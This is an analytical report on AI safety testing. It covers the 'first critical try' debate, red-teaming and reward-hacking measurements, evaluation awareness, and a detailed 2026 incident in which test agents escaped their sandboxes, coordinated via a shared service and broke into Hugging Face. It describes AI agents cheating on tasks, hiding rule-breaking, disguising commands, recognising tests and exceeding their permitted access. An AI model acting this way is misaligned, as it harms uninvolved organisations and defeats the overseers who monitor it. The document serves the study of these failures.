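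Yudkowsky set out his argument in 2022, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The first critical try is the first time an AI system's failure would be unrecoverable. By then, he wrote, people must have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. They can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but they cannot learn from an error that kills them. He thought that with unlimited retries, researchers would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound.

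His 2026 essay explains why he expects the earlier information to fall short. An experiment is safe only if the AI in it cannot defeat humanity, and an AI that reasons well will know that it can't, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do if it could win. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may be equally honest in both cases, but has much more reason to steal the billion.

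He also thinks moving from today's models to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would change conditions much more than moving a probe from a test chamber into space. NASA's engineers knew what space was like, but he argues that AI developers understand much less about what happens inside their models. He likens them to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict what a new one would do.

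Yudkowsky complains that critics keep answering claims he has not made. He does not say that every mistake with a superintelligence would be fatal, that disaster would have to be sudden, or that researchers should work everything out from pure theory. A country can lose many battles and recover, but it may get only one chance to win the war. He also does not accept that a clever plan for recovery removes the problem. He says that if a plan relies on several superintelligences keeping one another in check and it fails, nobody will be left to try a different one.

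### Christiano and Carlsmith: survivable failures can teach a great deal

Replying to the 2022 list, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often blurred two claims: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected researchers to get "a lot of feedback about what works" through ordinary research and development. Another researcher, Sam Marks, added that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve their methods.

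In an essay on the "first critical try", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the phrase makes some harmless situations sound alarming. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they could not learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison. They drink it anyway because poison is very unlikely. The likelihood of failure is therefore what matters, and the lack of a second chance does not determine it.

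Carlsmith also pointed out that people sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to teach them what they need. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in 1968, and in May 1969 Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface before turning back. Apollo 11 landed two months later. The programme had also learned from a 1967 fire on the ground that killed three astronauts in their capsule. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about first critical tries comes from a further claim, that AI offers no rehearsals as good as these, and he treats that claim as needing its own argument.

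He also asked whether people could avoid a critical try altogether. He distinguished four situations in which AI systems would be able to take power from humanity:

| What would be enough for a takeover | Carlsmith's view of preventing the situation |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough, and worth working towards |
| Several AIs acting together | Harder, since people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others, but blocking coordination could help |
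| Several AIs seeking power separately within a short time | Harder still, because blocking coordination would not prevent it |
| Several AIs seeking power separately over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people could notice and correct each case |

This is a useful addition because developers can try to reduce the number of situations in which everything depends on an AI's motives. But Carlsmith still expects that if companies keep building more capable systems, some group of AIs will probably be able to take over by coordinating, and he warns that people may not know when this becomes possible.

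### Narayanan and Kapoor: prepare to recover

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a single AI failure would be terminal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. In their view, a system would have to do well in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, so people would find out early if it badly misunderstood its instructions.

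Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience and worry about central control. They argue that if governments restricted powerful AI to a few companies, society would depend on those companies and become more fragile.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for incompetent systems, whose failures would show up in small jobs. It is weaker for a deceptive system that behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise, because that system would also perform well in minor roles. They regard deception as an important engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They may be right, but much then depends on how well that detection works. Somebody also has to enforce the gradual path to power they propose for AI, and the company policies that Carlucci and colleagues studied named nobody responsible for cutting back an agent's use.

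The disagreement with Yudkowsky over safety measures therefore rests on whether people will survive with enough control to recover. Resilience is a good strategy if they do, but he expects that they won't.

### The disagreement is about transfer

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith all think researchers should experiment on weaker systems and will learn something from doing so. They disagree about how much of what researchers learn will apply to stronger systems.

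Suppose researchers find 20 dangerous tendencies in weaker models and fix them all. If each fix independently has a 95% chance of holding in a much stronger model, the chance that all 20 hold is about 36%. If each has a 99.5% chance, it is about 90%. These numbers are invented, and one failed fix need not be fatal. The researchers learned the same 20 lessons in both cases, so the claim that experiments are valuable doesn't help us decide which case is closer to the truth.

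A fix might not hold for two reasons. A stronger model may have abilities that create new kinds of failure, much as a longer flight exposed a leak that did not matter on a shorter one. Or the model may have the same tendency but more reason to hide it. Marks's point about clumsy deception helps with both, since such deception gives researchers real examples to study. But if they train a model until they stop catching it, it may have become honest or only better at avoiding detection. They would need some other way to tell, such as examining what happens inside the model.

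### Testing the analogies

Mars Observer's valves would have leaked the same way whether or not anyone was watching, so a test on the ground could reveal the leak. An AI might recognise a test and mislead its engineers by behaving differently. Comparing AI to space probes may therefore make the AI problem look easier than it is.

The probes also relied on well-understood physics, while AI developers have no comparable theory of a model's motives. This difference also weakens the comparison with Apollo. NASA had good reason to think that gravity and rocket engines would work the same way on the last 15 kilometres as on the rest of the journey, but nobody has an equally good reason to think that an AI's behaviour will stay the same once it could take over.

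In other ways AI is much easier to test. NASA had only one Webb and could not test it where it would operate, whereas a developer can copy a model exactly and run the copies millions of times on the kind of computer it will use in service. Developers can also inspect a model's workings while it runs, and go back to an earlier version after a failure. These advantages help a lot with ordinary faults, but they help less if the model can tell a test from real use, or if the danger appears only when the model has powers that no safe test can give it.

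Yudkowsky's third example does include an opponent. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to stop a sudden German attack. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes forest instead, faster than the French command had expected, and France fell before it could rebuild its defences. Some readers objected that the forts did much of what their designers wanted, which was to push any attack elsewhere, and that the plans for meeting that attack were what failed.

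Another objection is that Germany also had only one chance, and it succeeded. Having a single attempt does not by itself make success unlikely, and in a conflict each side only has to do better than the other. An AI attempting a takeover might also be trying something for the first time, without practice. That is somewhat reassuring, but the two sides may not face the same consequences. Even if one takeover attempt failed, people might not prevent every later one, and a single success could be final.

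### Very hard, or how hard?

Several readers replied that the 2026 essay shows how hard the problem could be without measuring how hard it is. Mars Observer shows that experience, tests and good physics can all be insufficient, but Webb succeeded with the same kinds of help. A list of failures chosen to illustrate a danger can't show how common such failures are, and neither could a list of successes. One defender answered that the essay was only meant to establish that some failures can't be undone, and that Yudkowsky explains elsewhere why he expects alignment to be so difficult.

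That is a fair defence of the essay, but it leaves the main question open. Yudkowsky is right that a recovery plan can fail and that safe tests differ from the situation people most need to know about, but that doesn't show that the lessons will transfer badly enough to make disaster likely. Christiano's optimism has the same gap, because learning "a lot" may still not be enough. For a risk this large, though, the burden of proof should fall on a company that wants to build a system capable of taking over, not on its critics. The company should have to show that its fixes will hold.

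Developers could measure how well fixes carry over from one model to the next. Before training a stronger model, they could write down which fixes from the previous one they expect to keep working, then test each fix on the new model and publish the results, including the failures. Repeating this over several generations would show whether fixes were carrying over better or worse as models improved. Developers would still have to extrapolate to the first model that could take over. But if fixes often failed between models too weak to take over, developers would have little reason to trust them in one that could.

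## Red teaming and capability tests of AI models

AI companies test each new model before releasing it, which is their main way of finding dangers before the model harms anyone. Testers can work without a previous accident to learn from, but they must think of the right danger, build a test that resembles real use, and have some reason to believe that the model will behave the same way outside the test.

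Companies and outside researchers do four main kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Can testers make the model fail? | Thousands of people try to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules |
| Capability evaluation | What could the model do? | Testers ask it to break into a simulated company network |
| Propensity test | What does it tend to do? | Testers give it a routine task with a tempting shortcut and count how often it cheats |
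| Model organism | How does a particular flaw behave, and can anyone detect it? | Researchers train a model to cheat and study the result in a laboratory |

Biologists use the term "model organism" for species such as fruit flies, which are easier to study than people. In AI, it means a model that researchers have trained to have a flaw so that they can study the flaw safely.

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) held a month-long red-teaming contest in which participants tried to make 22 models misbehave in 44 specified ways. Of 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29 (Gray Swan, 2025). In a November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's tests.

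If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of breaking the most resistant model at least once, and about 25 for the least resistant. Since even the most resistant model sometimes failed, the useful result is how much effort a failure takes.

### Cheating on routine tasks

Gray Swan launched the tracker in December 2026. One of its propensity tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

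Gray Swan tested 20 models and keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. The table gives some of the results. The rates for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
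| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The results for Google's three models differ almost eightfold, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave. The test is better at ranking models than at showing that any one of them doesn't cheat. A model that doesn't cheat in five runs of a single variant could still, at 95% confidence, cheat on that variant up to 45% of the time.

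The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one test. AISI looked for cheating by five models in security tests with explicit rules, and all five broke the rules. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to search the transcripts may have missed some cases.

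### Models with a deliberate flaw

Deleting someone's file is a small harm, but it is worrying because such cheating "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher", according to a passage quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Researchers have trained models to cheat to test whether the behaviour carries over from one setting to another.

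*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks that vary in how much harm cheating would do and in whether anyone is overseeing the work. The researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where the harm was minor, and it then cheated much more often where the harm was serious. Human reviewers found that 88% of the scenarios that allowed cheating worked reliably, so some of the data are suspect, though probably not enough to explain a large effect.

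Another experiment more closely resembled how a company might cause the problem by accident. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from a real company's training process. Once it had learned to cheat on those tasks, it did worse on all six tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. A model trained on the same tasks but discouraged from cheating did not get worse on these tests.

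Together these results make low-stakes cheating a plausible warning sign. They don't show that a model with an 8% cheating rate is ten times as dangerous as one with 0.8%, because researchers trained these models to cheat far more consistently than most developers would.

Researchers can also use model organisms to test how well people find flaws in models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. The result is a clearer measure of performance than HAZOP teams usually get, but it may overstate the teams' ability, since a flaw that researchers planted could be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

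### Claude Mythos Preview: from question to decision

While training Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, Anthropic saw signs that it would be unusually capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests, the company then for the first time kept a new model out of its own coding tools for 24 hours to check whether it might damage internal systems. Staff ran about a dozen quick assessments, including a replay of a week of real requests from colleagues. They found no sign of a coherent harmful goal, and employees began using an early version on 24 February.

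The check missed the worst behaviour, and over the following weeks Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one test job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. In a security exercise, testers told it to get out of a closed computer system and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. It broke a rule and tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions.

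Anthropic blamed the misses on the short testing window, the small group of testers and the difficulty of simulating a long working session. Rarity alone could explain some of them, since by the rule of three testers need about 300,000 interactions to be fairly sure of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. The company could survive these failures, so it was able to work on preventing their recurrence. It changed the model's training and found no clear case of concealment in the final version.

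The capability evaluations measured what an attacker could do with the model. It solved all 35 challenges in one standard set on every attempt, which mostly showed that the set had become too easy. In a harder test, it was given known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some defences removed, and reliably produced working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, had done this only twice in several hundred attempts. In a test run by outsiders, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. An early version of the model failed against a simulated industrial site and could not find a new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date closed system.

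On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-behaved model so far and probably its riskiest. Both can be true, because a model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm overall. If a new model acts recklessly half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, expected harm rises fivefold, yet a company that measured only how often its models act recklessly would report an improvement.

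### Was the leap real?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that had also tested the model before its release, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen security tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The dispute arose partly because people had tested different versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the one that partners received in April was much better.

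The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. The evidence on how well models find flaws is less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

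The restriction looks reasonable even if the true lead was only three months. Anthropic did not need to be certain about the size of the leap to justify the restriction, because the company could lift it at any time, while nobody could undo a wave of attacks.

### What testers miss

Testers tend to find only what they look for. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) notes that one earlier audit of AI runs on security challenges found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis gave 23 such challenges to 22 models and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Without special instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Strict warnings cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although some models cheated more when warned.

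The gap between these audits is very large, but it is not a reliable measure of what the earlier ones missed, because the audits covered different models and counted different things. NIST, the US standards agency responsible for the 0.3% figure, had warned that its counts reflected what its tool detected and were not an absolute claim about any model.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. In Kouremetis's runs, the average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% once cheating no longer counted as success. Most other mistakes lead testers to underestimate a model. A success proves that the model has an ability, but it may fail only because testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% (by the exact version of the rule of three, at 95% confidence), and an attacker may need to succeed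 only once.

A result also applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. According to Epoch AI, the April version later completed one of AISI's simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

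Outside testers help with the first of these problems because they ask different questions and have less to gain from a good result. However, they usually have less time and access. One group had so little time to test Mythos Preview on AI research tasks that its results could only establish a minimum for what the model could do.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it has noticed that it is in one. Anthropic tried to measure this in Mythos Preview with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One method turns the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test, without mentioning it. Signs of recognition appeared in 7.6% of individual replies in the tests, but in only about 0.3%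 of replies in real coding work.

How often a model recognises tests on average matters less than which tests it recognises. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests at random, its true rate of misbehaviour is only about 1.75 times the measured rate (1 ÷ 0.57). But if it recognises every test of one dangerous behaviour, testers will measure zero for that behaviour whatever the true rate is. Anthropic found recognition especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown and about acting alone when the stakes were high, although the model's scores in those scenarios were not obviously different.

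The researchers then reran the tests on an early version of the model while suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising tests. The model became more willing to help people misuse it, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little, and overall it still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6. This is some of the best evidence available on the question, but researchers can suppress only the signals they have found, and one of their two detection methods was noisy and agreed only weakly with the other.

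The most recent figures are higher, but they are not comparable with April's 29%, which came from a different method and included cases where recognition may have had no effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that recognition of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The rates for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the choices changed. This seems fair, since a model that recognised every test and behaved identically in real use would cause no difficulty.

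Developers can also make tests harder to distinguish from real work. Anthropic plans to run more of its tests inside the tools its staff use. Replaying real requests also helps, but it cannot show what a model would do over a long session in which its own earlier actions matter.

### When the test does the damage

Realistic tests can cause harm. When AISI set up one security test incorrectly, a model that could not complete the task kept trying and reached internet services outside AISI's systems. An alarm went off, and AISI found no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that was not involved in the test.

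Ward (2026) objects in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that such tests endanger companies that never agreed to take part. Testers can meet that objection by cutting every connection to the outside world, but this makes the test less realistic and perhaps easier for the model to recognise. Chemists can learn about a large reactor by bursting a small sealed cell, but AI testers have no equally reliable way to scale down a dangerous ability while keeping everything else the same. If a model could do irreversible harm, a fully realistic test of whether it would is itself a first critical try.

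Capability evaluations at least expose bad behaviour while someone is watching. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by outside testers, includes 18 incidents from such evaluations. No agent on the list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident on it.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Before the Three Mile Island accident, a correct warning reached an office where nobody was required to act on it. AI companies try to avoid this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said in advance that they will add safeguards or hold a model back. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests by whether they relate to a "High" or a "Critical" threshold.

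Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a threshold affects a release. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released the model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards, and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. Anthropic added these safeguards without waiting for someone to build a weapon with a model's help, whereas the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has had to argue from past accidents.

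However, thresholds cover only the dangers that people foresaw when they set them. Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. Managers chose to do so after seeing the security results, so an important release decision depended on their judgement.

A threshold can also be badly worded. Anthropic admitted in April that on a very literal reading of its threshold, many models already gave "significant help" to people developing new weapons. It said it would probably rewrite the threshold, and had done so by August. The reason was sensible, but a company under pressure to release a model would have a motive to make the same kind of change. Outsiders need to see both versions and the test results to judge why a company changed its threshold.

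Some thresholds are hard to test. One of Anthropic's is met if AI compresses two years of research progress into one. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that overall progress had less than doubled in speed, partly because research also needs computing power. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

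A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, is close to one. So is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which sets out its argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims and treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. Critics can challenge any claim in such a document before an accident, whereas an accident report comes only afterward.

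Anthropic claims that a severe, pervasive and undetected flaw is "very unlikely". Its evidence is experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each of these alone makes such a flaw "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. If several generations of models had been recognising tests, both the record of the earlier models and the test results of the current ones would look better than they should. Anthropic lists undetected test recognition among the argument's limitations. It also claims to have thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. It has not been able to prove this, and neither has any HAZOP or STPA team for its own analysis.

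In September Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because of what companies had disclosed about incidents during cybersecurity tests.

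## An AI accident with warnings: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. People could recover from the accident and learn from it. OpenAI shut the agents down and published what it had found, and other companies searched their own records. But agents had been getting around the same restrictions since May, staff had noticed more than once, and OpenAI had finished a round of repairs only days before the break-in. The case therefore shows how well a company learned from both the early warnings and the accident.

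The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software, and agents used it to leave each other messages. They reached the internet, and then Hugging Face, by exploiting software flaws and using login details that people had left exposed online.

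According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's customers were not affected.

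### Two months of warnings

| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Looked for ways around restrictions when files they needed were missing, and began leaving notes for one another | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
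| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff blocked the known route and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its security tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet by a different route and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face |

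The break-in came 46 days after agents first reached the internet and two weeks after the June alert. On 17 July OpenAI, still unaware that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe.

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to understand, because the responders had worked out what was happening. They connected the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain why. A test in which agents try to break into software probably sets off many alarms, so this one may have looked ordinary.

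The team that noticed the behaviour in May had not made it widely known. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. As with the memo about Davis-Besse, the warning had not reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they should have done so.

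### Why the first repair failed

In the July repair, staff closed the route they knew about. They removed a shared login, restricted what agents could ask the service to do, and told the service's manufacturer about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. On 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the service failed. But agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new version came online.

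Closing one route to an accident helps less when something is searching for others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has ten flaws, any of which would let agents out, and that agents have a 50% chance of finding each during a long run. Fixing one flaw lowers the chance that they get out from 99.9% to 99.8%. OpenAI therefore also needed to ask what had made the agents search.

Part of the answer is that some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

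Training had made the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model that gets a reward for completing a task becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did. OpenAI had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent found a way to copy the original and received the full reward. OpenAI reviewed its records after the accident and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs behind the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had also increased.

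The research model was in training while agents had the first message board and internet access. It had probably learned to look for similar channels, and rebuilding the service could not remove that habit. The Louisville plant made a similar mistake when it fitted bigger relief valves for one recipe without finding out why the mixture was dangerous.

### What the investigations established

OpenAI's report covers the period from the first signs to the clean-up and gives the company's explanation and plans. METR's report covers a much shorter period, mostly 7–13 July, but examines the agents' reasoning more closely. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the work for METR's report.

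The two reports differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that they were looking online for solutions to the test. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

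This difference matters for prevention because a company that thought its agents wanted the answers might hide the answers better, which would not have stopped this attack.

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. OpenAI quotes one that hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

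METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, an agent had disguised a command it was running. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. Investigators of AI accidents therefore have to consider whether the agent tampered with the record of its own actions, which crash investigators don't have to do with an aircraft and its flight recorder.

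METR's investigation had other limits:

- The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove anything that was not already public, although METR wrote that it had removed nothing else important beyond what the report points out.
- They did not examine the earlier training incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned remedies. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.
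- They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI to read them. The model they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.
- They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and acknowledged that this had affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction.

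A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access the NTSB gets after a plane crash. METR itself wants more for a true root-cause investigation, including searching the training data for similar behaviour and retraining models without parts of the data to see what changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

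Without that kind of experiment, OpenAI can show that the behaviour increased during training but not how much this contributed to the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on 80 real training tasks that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations. The same model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. This result makes OpenAI's explanation considerably more believable, though it doesn't establish the cause of the July attack.

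### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's second set of remedies went much further than its first. The company isolated risky tests more strictly and removed the shared service from them. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It is now training models to stop when a task looks broken and report the problem.

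OpenAI had already been monitoring many models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, but not in these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. The company says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

That is good, but OpenAI had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. A new rule for severe alerts may therefore matter more than the better monitor. It requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the company had classed the alert as severe, the staff on duty on 27 June would have had little excuse under this rule to let the test run.

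The response could still be slow. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause might take an hour. On 11 July, 26 minutes passed between agents first extracting secrets from Hugging Face and posting its login details for other agents to use. Pausing within an hour would have been fast enough during the three days of preparation before that, but not once the break-in was under way. OpenAI's eventual goal is for severe alerts to shut down a test automatically.

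### Was it a rare combination?

OpenAI describes the accident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that worked on them for a very long time, and messages that led other agents astray. These conditions do not look independent, because an agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep trying and to look for help. Message boards had also appeared in several forms since May, and agents created another within days of losing the previous one.

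Behaviour that is rare in one agent may also be likely in a large group. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. There is about an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would start one, and the others could then join it.

OpenAI also argues, with some evidence, that the safeguards in its products would have caught the behaviour. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task. Another safeguard, a second model that reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the transcripts OpenAI tried it on.

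These results are reassuring about people using ChatGPT, but less so about OpenAI's own research. The filters OpenAI had turned off for dangerous cyber activity would also have flagged ordinary attempts at ExploitGym, so switching them on would have spoiled the test. The second model is more promising because it could let an agent attack its assigned target while blocking attacks on anything else.

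Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough at a large scale. If one agent in 1,000 would attack outsiders without the product safeguards, one in 100,000 would do so with them, and a company that ran a million agents should still expect ten attacks. OpenAI also chose and tuned some of these checks after it knew what had happened, so a fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the people building the checks had not yet seen.

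### Did other companies learn from it?

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own security tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which is far less time than the Chemical Safety Board takes.

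The incidents went back to April, before the attack on Hugging Face. Neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic might have gone on missing its own accidents if OpenAI had kept quiet.

The immediate cause differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected to it. In one case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked the real one. In another, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system, but stopped when it identified the system as real.

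Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. By the rule of three, a tester would need roughly 70,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing at least one such event. This estimate is too low, because four of the six runs used the same badly named target and were not independent.

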